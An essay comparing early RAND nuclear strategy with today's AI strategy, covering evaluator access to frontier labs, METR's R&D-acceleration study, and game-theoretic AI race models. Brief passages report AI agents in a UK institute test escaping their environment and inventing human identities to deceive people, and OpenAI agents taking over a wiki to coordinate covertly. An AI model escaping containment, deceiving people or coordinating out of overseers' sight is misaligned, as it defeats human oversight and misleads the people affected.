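
Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest to holding both kinds of secret. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name, gave it more work on crime and national security, and announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute depends on agreements with companies for access to models, but it runs the models itself, so it can learn things that their developers have not told it. During one of its security tests, AI agents got out of their test environment and invented human identities to deceive people, according to Techdirt, a technology news site. The institute published an account of the incident.

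Its American counterpart started with similar powers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major models before and after release, and that November it formed a task force with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others to look for dangers to national security. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025, and it has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

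The government has also kept its testing rules secret. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some of this secrecy may be sensible, since a company could train a model to do well on tests it knew about. But outside strategists now lack the government's knowledge of AI as well as the companies'.

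Some organisations can use models that the public can't. In 2026 Anthropic at first gave its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations that could use them to fix their software. These organisations learn what the models can do, but not how Anthropic made them or what the company is building next. They can also lose access suddenly. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off two newly released models after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them, according to Techdirt.

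Think tank analysts with clearances can see some government secrets, but they have no right to see a private company's. RAND employs such analysts because it still does classified work for the Defense Department, but a clearance only lets them see what a particular project requires. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has no government client for its main work, so no official needs to show its staff anything.

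### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, has had the nearest thing to RAND's access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, some of its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal records of test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. The work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time, or about half a year of one person's work, while Wohlstetter and three colleagues had nearly three years for theirs.

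METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR wrote that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", explaining that the material could help competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and to describe the important ones.

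Access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report let METR reach a judgement that nobody could have reached from the public version alone. In the public version, Anthropic put the gain in research speed from AI at less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

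It is less clear whether outsiders needed METR to tell them about the speed-up itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought people had little reason to be surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and its leaders had been issuing warnings for months. Yet Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed outside researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3, and METR's own team had not expected much either. Companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate how fast they are moving, so people discount what they say. METR's access added to what Anthropic had said and made it more believable.

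It did not settle why the speed-up happened. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread by a pseudonymous writer, noted that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason through problems step by step, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic might simply have got the same benefit later. To test this, an outsider would want to know when Anthropic expanded that kind of training and by how much. METR saw figures on the company's training and thought causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, but readers can't check its reasoning against most of its evidence.

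Access to RAND's bomber study was also restricted, and the Air Force had its own reasons to keep the findings quiet. But RAND could give all its evidence to officers who had the power to move the bombers, whereas Anthropic is the only party with whom METR can discuss everything. Congress could demand the full report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should.

Evaluators don't always work under such tight limits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reported no redactions that mattered to its conclusions beyond those noted in the text. Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let several independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. OpenAI has made a similar commitment. If the companies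 keep these promises, a small group of outsiders would see more of the industry than any one company's employees do.

### Whether broad facts are enough

Wallsten thinks AI strategists can do without secret information, because Schelling and Wohlstetter needed to know only the broad parameters of nuclear weapons. He is right that an AI strategist doesn't need to inspect a model's inner workings, any more than Schelling needed enriched uranium. But his argument works only if the broad facts are public. Newspapers reported the power of the first atomic bomb in August 1945. Companies hold the corresponding facts about AI, such as how much computing a frontier model takes, how far private models are ahead of public ones, and how fast progress is accelerating.

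Broad strategic facts have been secret before. The number of Soviet missiles was one of the broadest, and well-informed Americans got it badly wrong until they had satellite images.

Insiders also disagree about which numbers to use. Nuclear strategists could compare bombs by their explosive yield. Pachocki would track AI progress mainly by how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jared Kaplan objects that this misses later training, in which the model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than its o3 model by Pachocki's measure, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index and o3 scored 149. A limit based on Pachocki's measure could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Outsiders can join this argument only because OpenAI and Anthropic decided to publish.

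Wallsten says none of the work he wants from his institute requires a company's model weights or training data. That is probably true, but some of it requires other inside information. Building formal models of competition requires no secrets, at least until someone wants to put realistic numbers in them. The institute would also judge each year whether companies' safety policies restrain them, and it could do part of this from published documents. Wallsten cites Coggins and colleagues (2025), who read OpenAI's policy closely and found that it lets the chief executive override safety decisions. But seeing that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold required access to the private risk report.

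The institute would also study accidents to establish shared facts, but it would depend on companies to admit them. Techdirt notes that OpenAI seems to have known many months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to work together on tasks. The Federation of American Scientists objects to this kind of dependence in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that nobody should accept important claims about AI entirely on faith in an institution.

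Wallsten's other reason for avoiding access is that a researcher who depends on a company's goodwill may become reluctant to criticise it. METR's record is mildly reassuring. In May 2026 METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a poorly designed staff survey. Three months later Anthropic gave METR access for the longer study. But this is only one company, which wanted outside scrutiny at the time and could have chosen another evaluator or none.

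### Which disputes depend on secrets

Full access to company and government files would quickly settle some disagreements in AI strategy but not others. The table sorts several of these disagreements by what an analyst would need to know.

| Dispute | Closed facts that matter | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI is speeding up AI research | Scores and training records of unreleased models | Companies; METR in part |
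| Whether a computing threshold catches the strongest models | Computing used for each model | Companies |
| Whether a rival could steal a model | Companies' defences and the skill of foreign spies | Companies and intelligence agencies |
| How far behind Chinese developers are | Models that Chinese companies have not released | Chinese companies; perhaps intelligence agencies |
| Whether a treaty could stop a secret project | Computing a dangerous model needs; location of hidden data centres | Companies know the first, intelligence agencies the second |
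| Whether competition leads companies to neglect safety | Some internal decisions, though much of their conduct is public | Companies in part |
| What would make a threat against a rival's AI project believable | Few for the general argument, many for a particular case | Governments |
| Who should control very powerful AI | None | Nobody |

The treaty is the hardest case. A company engineer may know how small a computing centre could be and still train a dangerous model, and an intelligence analyst may know how many centres of that size a rival could hide. Neither can judge alone whether a rival could evade the treaty, and the engineer probably lacks the clearance to hear what the analyst knows. RAND solved a similar problem in the 1950s by having people cleared to see the Air Force's data work with others who could calculate what a bomb would do to a parked aircraft. That was awkward even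 though one government owned both sets of facts, and it would probably be harder when a company owns one of them.

The questions closest to Schelling's work on bargaining and threats can be studied with little secret information. With public sources and some knowledge of history, a scholar could make progress on how rivals might reassure each other about AI, or what would make a warning credible. Secrecy may explain why outsiders are often wrong about how fast AI is moving, but it is a poor explanation for any shortage of new ideas about how rivals should behave.

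## Game theory and the mixing of disciplines

If secrecy doesn't explain a shortage of new ideas about rivals, the choice of people might. RAND put mathematicians, physicists, economists and social scientists in one building, and many accounts credit nuclear strategy to that mixture, and especially to game theory. AI strategy groups also mix disciplines, and some have taken up game theory again. It is fairly clear how RAND brought these people together, but much less clear what the mathematics contributed.

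### How RAND mixed its staff

RAND's first recruits were mostly engineers and physicists, and the mathematician John Williams thought they were not enough. Prasad and Schneider report that he told General LeMay that RAND needed "every facet of human knowledge to apply to problems", and that LeMay, once persuaded, urged him to hire whoever he needed. In 1947 Williams held an invitation-only conference in New York. The guests included Brodie, the economist Charles Hitch, the sociologist Hans Speier, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the screenwriter Leo Rosten. Many of the guests later joined RAND.

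According to Sent, RAND paid about 50% more than equivalent university jobs and required no teaching. The work also attracted people. In *The fog of strategy*, Augier and Marshall report that the economist Alain Enthoven recalled joining to work on big problems for the country, which meant more to him than a few articles in economics journals.

Each researcher belonged to a department with a disciplinary name, which made it easier to go back to a university later. Projects took people from several departments, and departments also hired from outside their disciplines, as when mathematics hired an anthropologist and aeronautics hired a physician. Prasad and Schneider describe mathematicians who, while modelling how drugs move through the bloodstream, found a way to solve a class of equations that later helped others understand the paths of ballistic missiles.

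Colleagues attacked each other's drafts and put new ideas through sessions known as "murder boards". This may have been easier with such a young staff. Drafts seem to have circulated widely. In their memorandum *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) thanked 33 colleagues by name for criticism and advice, including Barlow the radar engineer, Speier the sociologist, Brodie and Schelling. The acknowledgement doesn't show how harsh the criticism was or whether it changed the text.

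Mixing disciplines did not guarantee good work, since Paxson's failed bombing study also drew on many fields. The clearest benefit was that strategists could get technical facts from colleagues, and Schelling's most famous model shows why they needed those facts.

### The fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and finding a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether the same logic could lead two rational governments to attack each other.

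In a simplified example with invented numbers, two countries each choose whether to wait or strike. If both wait, each gets 0. If one strikes first, it gets −20 and the other gets −100, because the attack destroys most of the victim's bombers on the ground. If both strike at once, each gets −60. Neither gains from war, so two countries that trusted each other would both wait.

Now let p be the chance, in one country's estimation, that the other will strike. Its expected results are:

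- Waiting: 0 × (1 − p) − 100p = −100p
- Striking: −20 × (1 − p) − 60p = −20 − 40p

Striking is better when −20 − 40p is greater than −100p, which means when p is greater than 1/3. A government that wants no war should therefore attack once it thinks the chance that it is about to be attacked is more than one in three. The other government can make the same calculation, so its fear of a strike gives it a reason to strike.

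If both countries have second-strike forces, striking first achieves much less, because the victim keeps enough weapons to hit back. The striker gets −60, the victim −70, and each gets −65 if both strike. Waiting is worth −70p, and striking is worth −60 × (1 − p) − 65p, or −60 − 5p. Striking is better only when 65p is greater than 60, so the threshold rises to 12/13, and a government would have to be about 92 per cent sure of an attack before striking made sense.

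In both versions, the loss when both sides strike is halfway between the striker's loss and the victim's. The threshold is then twice the striker's loss divided by the sum of the two losses, so doubling every loss leaves it unchanged. Bigger bombs alone don't make this kind of crisis more dangerous, as long as they make war worse in the same proportion for the side that strikes and the side that waits. A large advantage to going first lowers the threshold.

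Basing decides how large that advantage is. Bombers parked in the open within reach of the enemy increase their owner's loss from waiting, and reduce the enemy's loss from attacking. The same formula also gives a result for the case in which only one side protects its bombers:

| Whose bombers can survive an attack | Chance of attack at which the US should strike | Chance of attack at which the Soviet Union should strike |
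|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 33% | 33% |
| Only the American ones | 44% | 75% |
| Both sides' | 92% | 92% |

Protecting only the American bombers makes the Soviet Union much less likely to strike out of fear, but it does little to reduce the American temptation to strike, because the United States can still gain a lot by destroying Soviet bombers on the ground. Protecting the Soviet bombers reduces that temptation much more. This is why the strategists reached the odd conclusion that a country may have an interest in the safety of its enemy's weapons.

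Schelling also noticed that, contrary to the usual view of disarmament, a higher limit on missiles can be safer when the worry is surprise attack. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, an enemy needs about 200 to bring it down to 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs about 800, and if it has 800, about 2,400. If a treaty limited both sides to 200, either could bring the other down to about 100 by firing everything it had, but neither could do so if the limit were 800. The higher limit does leave far more weapons that could be used if deterrence fails.

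### How much of this was game theory

Schelling first tried a simple game of this kind, and Wilson explains why he gave it up. Schelling had expected two frightened governments to make each other gradually more likely to attack. Instead, the game produced only a threshold, below which both sides waited and above which both attacked.

His second model was about false alarms. By then the Air Force was putting as many as a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert, and in April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how a mistaken radar signal could send up both sides' bombers, which would meet over the Arctic, where each fleet would conclude that the other was attacking. In Schelling's model, the better a country's radar is at detecting a real attack, the more likely a seagull is to trigger a false alarm. Each side keeps adjusting its readiness to react as the other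 side's chance of attacking by mistake changes.

In a much simpler version, again with invented numbers, each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 1 percentage point plus a fraction of the other side's chance. If the fraction is a half, the two chances settle at 2 points each. If it is nine-tenths, they settle at 10. If it is one or more, each increase provokes an equal or larger one, and the chances keep rising. Schelling's condition for stability was that the product of the two sides' fractions must be less than one. Better protection helps here too, since a country whose forces can survive an attack doesn't have to react to every alarm. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* gave this as a reason to want such forces.

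Each side in this model assumes that the other's chance of attacking will stay as it is and reacts to it, without trying to work out what the other is thinking. This is why Wilson traces the idea of stability to Keynesian economics rather than game theory, even though the paper begins with a game.

Schelling often said much the same about his work. He spent perhaps a hundred hours in 1957 reading a new textbook on game theory, but in 1964 he wrote that blaming game theory for strategic thinking was "not a bad guess", though a wrong one. After he won the 2005 Nobel prize in economics for game-theory analysis, he remarked that he had written the two publications the committee stressed most before he knew any game theory. Martin Shubik, a pioneer of the field, found little evidence of its formal methods in *The Strategy of Conflict*, and the game theorist Barry O'Neill calls game theory's influence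 on nuclear strategy a "myth". Others defend Schelling's approach. The economist Avinash Dixit, whom Sent quotes, thought Schelling's books proved that an author can be logically rigorous without much mathematics.

The mathematics could also support a very different policy. If one number in the first example changes, so that a country that strikes first gains 10 instead of losing 20, striking is better whatever the other side does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Field describes how von Neumann, who saw the contest with the Soviet Union that way, concluded that the United States should attack at once. Field thinks that deterrence works only because real governments are less selfish or less rational than the theory assumes. That seems too strong. With the original numbers, even a successful attack leaves the attacker worse off than peace, so two perfectly selfish countries can both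 wait. Von Neumann and Schelling disagreed about the value of winning a nuclear war, and game theory could not settle that disagreement.

Game theory gave the strategists a compact way of writing down a conflict in which both sides could lose. Schelling had hoped for more, but he wrote in 1980 that he had been mistaken to expect game theorists to turn towards practical problems. Most had stayed with the mathematics. A journal editor had recently made him remove a few small payoff tables from an article on arms control, in case they intimidated readers.

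He also learned from games in which officials played out a crisis, and from 1958 he helped run at least a dozen of them. In the Berlin games of 1961, whose players included Henry Kissinger, he could not get a war started or get either side to think seriously about using nuclear weapons, according to Sent. RAND's games about advanced AI descend more from this tradition than from von Neumann's game theory.

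### Models of an AI race

The best-known formal model of competition in AI is nearly the opposite of Schelling's work, because it is entirely mathematical and quite abstract. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

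How much skill counts compared with cutting corners also matters, as does enmity, meaning how much a team minds if a rival succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for teams that know nobody's skill, not even their own, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a few cases. "Range of skill" is the highest skill a team can have, on a scale where skipping all precautions is worth 1.

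| Case | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, range of skill 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, range of skill 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, range of skill 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, range of skill 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The figures are the chance of disaster. More knowledge usually makes things worse. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, so a close race is dangerous. The exception is the last row, where skill counts for little and the teams don't hate each other much. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge there, though ignorance is still safest.

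Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found the effect less one-sided. States may compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race, but compete harder and neglect safety when they learn they are close. On this view, a company that publishes how capable its unreleased models are, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do, could calm or alarm its rivals, depending on how close they are.

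Besides its rivals' skill, a company might learn whether they have stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can stop developing AI but cannot start again. The risk of a disaster that ruins both grows as the more advanced firm progresses, and it ends only when both have stopped. Beyond a certain point, each firm would like to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than a point that can be calculated from the model. But if the news takes time, each would rather stop second, once it is sure its rival has stopped. They still always stop, though somewhat late, if the delay is short enough, but if it is long, both may continue until the disaster happens.

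Together, these models suggest that outsiders should treat two kinds of openness differently. Telling a rival how good your AI models are can make a race more dangerous, while letting it confirm that you have stopped usually makes stopping easier. Fudenberg and Koh found an exception here too. When firms can quickly confirm a stop, each loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, and if they aren't sure that their rival is rational, this can prevent an early stop that both would otherwise have made.

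*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. For illustration, suppose that being first to AGI is worth 100 and being second is worth 20. If only one country accelerates, the careful one has a one-in-five chance of being first. If both make the same choice, their chances are even. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent. That gain is worth 24, which is 30 per cent of the 80-point difference between first and second.

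The country has to weigh this gain against the harm from the extra risk, which falls on both countries if either accelerates. If they think that harm is less than 24, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. If they think it is more, being careful is the best reply to a careful rival, though accelerating is still the best reply to a rival that accelerates. The first case is von Neumann's case for war, and the second has the same structure as Schelling's surprise attack. Once again, the mathematics shows what depends on the number but can't supply it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) in effect dispute the number, because they think that people who favour racing underestimate the dangers and overestimate what the winner would gain.

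Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both countries sabotage each other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of attacking first, and each makes the rivalry worse. Only the last version, in which dangers such as misuse and loss of control build up over time, gives the two countries a reason to cooperate on preventing the spread of AGI.

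The two RAND reports, published about six months apart, differ on what happens when the countries play more than once. In Abraham and colleagues' game, repetition can help because each country can punish the other for speeding up, provided AGI is probably some way off and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. In Root's game, repetition increases the pressure to compete. Both could be right about their own games, but an official asking whether years of dealing with China would make cooperation easier would have to judge which assumptions fit the world.

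Experiments can test some of these assumptions, and Schelling thought strategists needed more experiments. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he argues that analysts can't work out by deduction alone how people with mixed motives will play. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. This fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which weak teams take risks to catch up. The result is only suggestive about governments, because players in an experiment have no generals or voters to answer to.

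### Who does the work on AI

There doesn't seem to be a published count of AI strategists by field of training. The best available evidence is how their organisations describe themselves and who writes their papers.

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI is described as having experts ranging from technologists to political scientists. The three people who wrote its prisoner's dilemma report have doctorates in economics, computer science and mathematics. They thank thirteen colleagues by name, plus two reviewers (a RAND economist and a professor of economics and computer science), so the old habit of circulating drafts seems to survive in some form. Joel Predd, who has co-written much of the centre's work on strategy, is a senior engineer, according to Faggella in *Competitive and Cooperative Dynamics of AGI*. For the papers that RAND and Perry World House commissioned together, the organisers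 chose specialists in AI, international relations and national security, including the political scientists Sarah Kreps and James Fearon, and Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy. The Anthropic Institute began with a similar mix of engineers and social scientists.

Computer science, economics and political science are therefore well represented, which is sensible. A group that contains all three has people who can model a race, estimate how fast a rival might move, and explain how states have behaved in other races. In one respect these groups are better placed than RAND was in 1946, because they had social scientists from the start.

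History, psychology, anthropology and sociology seem poorly represented. None of these descriptions covers them, apart from Anthropic's broad phrase "social scientists". Some staff may well have such training, since organisations describe themselves in broad terms, and historians such as Ferguson write about AI from universities. But early RAND sought out people from these fields. Besides inviting Mead, it employed Nathan Leites, who wrote *The Operational Code of the Politburo* (1951), a study of how Soviet leaders thought about politics.

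Someone like Leites would be useful to the people who build race models. The RAND prisoner's dilemma report assumes that both countries see the risks and rewards the same way, though it acknowledges in its limitations section that they may not. Whether Chinese leaders think the danger of racing is above or below the critical value depends on the particular people involved and the Communist Party's habits. A researcher who reads Chinese and has studied how the leadership makes decisions can learn more about this than a modeler can by adding another equation.

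AI strategy has a gap in the study of organisations, as RAND did. In the 1960s Andrew Marshall and James Schlesinger, who both later held senior posts in the Pentagon, tried to set up a department of organisational behaviour at RAND, where they were analysts. They wanted to draw on the work of Herbert Simon and others who had studied how firms actually make decisions. According to Augier and Marshall, RAND never created the department. Schlesinger thought that treating a large organisation as one rational person was among the worst errors in debates about defence.

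All the race models above treat a team, firm or country as a single player. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team picks its level of safety as one person would. In a real company, a safety researcher, a product manager and a chief executive may each want a different release date, and the level of safety depends partly on which of them has the power to delay the release.

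## Whether anyone with power listened, and whether dissent was tolerated

A RAND study changed policy only if someone who commanded bombers or controlled a budget acted on it. Frank Stanton, the chairman of RAND's board, thought that without the attention of the Air Force's leaders "there wasn't any way you could get the output implemented or considered". In the interview published by Columbia University Libraries, he recalls that the Secretary of the Air Force and the chief of staff visited RAND at one time or another, and that some of the ablest younger officers lived in Santa Monica while they worked on studies. The Air Force was close enough to act on RAND's advice, but it also had many chances to object.

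### Findings the Air Force disliked

In the late 1950s the Navy was developing Polaris, a missile that a submerged submarine could fire. Polaris threatened the Air Force's hold on long-range nuclear weapons. Prasad and Schneider report that the Air Force asked RAND for a study showing that Polaris was inferior to bombers, but RAND concluded that it was superior. Another study, in 1959, challenged the effectiveness of the B-70, a bomber the Air Force wanted to fly at three times the speed of sound.

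"Superior" depends on the measure, as Paxson had discovered. A bomber can carry larger bombs than a submarine's missile, and its crew can turn back. But RAND had learned from the base study to ask what would survive a Soviet attack, and a submarine at sea is very hard to find. In May 1959 Wohlstetter and Rowen listed the mobile weapons RAND was investigating for the mid-1960s, including missiles that moved over land or on barges, extensions of the Polaris idea and a nuclear-powered aircraft. RAND still sided with the Air Force, and its analysts wanted the Air Force to have weapons as hard to destroy as the Navy's.

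The Air Force froze RAND's budget the same year, though nobody can say how much of that was punishment.

Betts (1997), in *Should Strategic Studies Survive?*, argues that military writers are tied to their services, so only civilians can easily offer analysis independent of a service's doctrine. One of his examples is Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer who criticized the Army's doctrine in Vietnam and retired as a lieutenant colonel.

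### The row over surrender

RAND's worst political trouble came from Congress. In 1958 one of its researchers, Paul Kecskemeti, published *Strategic Surrender*, a history of victory and defeat since the First World War. *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (American Diplomacy, 2004) says the closing chapter suggested that the threat of nuclear attack alone might sometimes make a country give in. Kecskemeti also asked Americans to reconsider their dislike of compromise. The Defense Department told senators that the book's main purpose was to learn what might make America's enemies surrender.

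That August, Thomas Phillips, a retired brigadier general, reported in the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that research agencies working for the Pentagon were studying whether the United States could fight on after an all-out nuclear attack, and that one of them was studying when surrender would be advisable. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force Secretary, used the article to argue that President Eisenhower had neglected defence.

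Senator Richard Russell of Georgia was more concerned about the word "surrender" than about missiles. He proposed an amendment to a spending bill that barred the use of federal money to study "when and how or in what circumstances" the United States should surrender, and cut off the salary of any official who commissioned such a study. One senator tried to bring the debate back to what Kecskemeti had written, and another wanted the government to dismiss any employee who had taken part. Several senators thought the amendment unnecessary but feared that voting against it would look like voting for surrender. It passed 88 to 2, and Time called it the year's silliest issue.

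Phillips then complained that readers had blamed the wrong study. *More About Strategic Surrender*, his letter in Air Force Magazine, explains that the surrender study belonged to another agency, which he had not identified, and that he had mentioned RAND's book only as a sign of how people were thinking. American Diplomacy treats the surrender study as a misunderstanding. But it also reports evidence that supports Phillips: a Pentagon official told senators that a wider study of all-out war covered the conditions in which surrender might be an option. RAND seems to have taken the blame for somebody else's research.

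The question was worth answering. Phillips cited an Army research group's estimate that an attack could kill between 15 and 90 million Americans, and an Air Force general who said that a country still able to resist has something to bargain with. Schelling's work was close to the question of how a losing government could use that bargaining power before it was gone. Green objected that analysts left out options, and in this case the Senate voted to remove one.

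Prasad and Schneider say the episode made RAND's managers think about domestic politics and, together with the later trouble over the New York police, made RAND more cautious. The effect on strategy is hard to see at first, because Schelling had his most productive year there straight afterwards. RAND's tolerance had limits even before the row. In July 1958 Herman Kahn wrote a paper urging the Air Force to shelter its weapons. Hounshell found that one research manager apparently disliked its circulation outside the Air Force, and that another colleague thought the paper on the whole "undesirable". The mathematician Richard Bellman had serious trouble keeping his security clearance, which was the government's decision rather than RAND's, and some of his colleagues shunned him while the trouble lasted.

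### The threat to close

The Air Force tested RAND's independence most directly in 1962, when Collbohm threatened to close RAND rather than accept Zuckert's terms, and won. Max Golden, Zuckert's deputy, described his meeting with Collbohm in a memorandum that Hounshell found in General LeMay's papers. Golden listened for over an hour, then told Collbohm, apparently with some sarcasm, that his dedication was overwhelming. He added that the Air Force, unlike RAND, could not allow itself "the callous luxury of jeopardizing the national interest".

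Hounshell takes this to show how much the Air Force valued RAND. The Air Force may have had another reason to keep RAND open, since it would have had to explain a closure to McNamara, Zuckert's superior. By 1962 several former RAND people worked for McNamara, and his office was becoming a RAND client.

Either way, Collbohm's position protected his staff. An officer who disliked a study could not dismiss its author, who worked for RAND. He could only put pressure on the whole organisation, and Collbohm, as its president, was prepared to call his bluff.

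### RAND people in the Pentagon

RAND's influence on the Kennedy administration began before the election. Hounshell writes that its research helped shape Kennedy's campaign position on defence, including the claim of a missile gap. Rowen (1960) wrote *National Security and the American Economy in the 1960's* for a congressional committee on which Kennedy sat. McNamara then brought analysts from RAND and similar places into the Pentagon, where they became known as the "Whiz Kids". *Thinking About America's Defense*, the memoir of Kent, an Air Force officer who joined McNamara's staff in 1962, describes them as recruits to an effort to make defence decisions more rational. Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics department, became the Pentagon's comptroller. The book on defence economics he had written with his colleague Roland McKean was the newcomers' manual.

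Their most lasting change was programme budgeting. Each service had previously drawn up its own budget, so bombers competed with other Air Force spending and missile submarines with other Navy spending. Hitch's system grouped weapons by purpose, whichever service owned them, and compared what each weapon achieved for its cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that another $100 million would add four warheads likely to survive a Soviet attack if spent on bombers, and seven if spent on submarines. Moving $100 million from bombers to submarines would then gain three surviving warheads at no extra cost. A planner keeps moving money until another $100 million would add the same number either way. According to Betts, Brodie asked for this kind of reasoning in 1949, when he wrote that choices between weapons should follow marginal utility instead of slogans such as "balanced force". The method has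 the same weakness as Paxson's study, because somebody still has to decide that surviving warheads are the right thing to count.

President Johnson extended the system to nearly all executive agencies in 1965. Many officers resented the people who ran it. Alain Enthoven, one of the best known, is supposed to have told a general, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have."

Some of them gained influence but muted their dissent. William Kaufmann, who had made his name by publicly attacking an official doctrine, joined the Pentagon as a consultant in 1961 and wrote speeches and reports for seven defence secretaries. Li (2018), in *Realistically imagining the unimaginable*, a Columbia University history thesis, argues that he shaped policy through these drafts but never believed either side could usefully fight a nuclear war. He thought the money would do more good in conventional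 forces, and Li finds that he argued this more boldly after he moved to the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

### Whether influence ended the new ideas

Strategists produced few major new ideas after the move to Washington began. One explanation is that the people who had the ideas went into government, where they mostly applied what they had learned before. One example is Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst who later ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for decades. Schutte (2015), in *Casting Net Assessment*, concludes that most of Marshall's formative ideas had emerged before he entered government in the early 1970s.

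But if government jobs were the main cause, strategists who stayed in universities should have kept producing new ideas. Instead, the whole field declined. Walt (1991), in *The Renaissance of Security Studies*, gives other reasons. By the mid-1960s strategists understood the central questions about deterrence, and existing theory could not settle the rest. For example, an American ability to strike first might make the promise to defend Europe more believable, but it also made war more likely. The founders also trained few academics to succeed them. Wohlstetter's students at Chicago and Kaufmann's at MIT tended to become consultants and officials.

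Walt's third reason is the Vietnam War, which cast doubt on systems analysis and the theory of bargaining, and made the study of military affairs unfashionable in many universities. Walt thinks this left the war's opponents less able to challenge official claims, such as that American credibility was at stake. If Kuklick is right that the strategists had little effect on policy, they were blamed for a war they hadn't caused, but the blame still damaged their field.

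Vietnam and the exhaustion of the original questions therefore seem to have mattered more than the move to Washington, though the move slowed the recovery by taking away people who might have trained successors. Until about 1960, the Air Force's power to act had mostly helped. The Air Force gave Wohlstetter a real decision to study, the data to study it, and officers who could move the bombers.

Walt suggests that, even in the good years, closeness to a powerful client led the strategists to see national security in excessively military terms. Like Rapoport, he notes that they took Soviet hostility for granted. Warnings that two frightened countries can drive each other into conflict came mainly from academic peace researchers, who had no such client, and officials took little notice.

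### Chips and the American government

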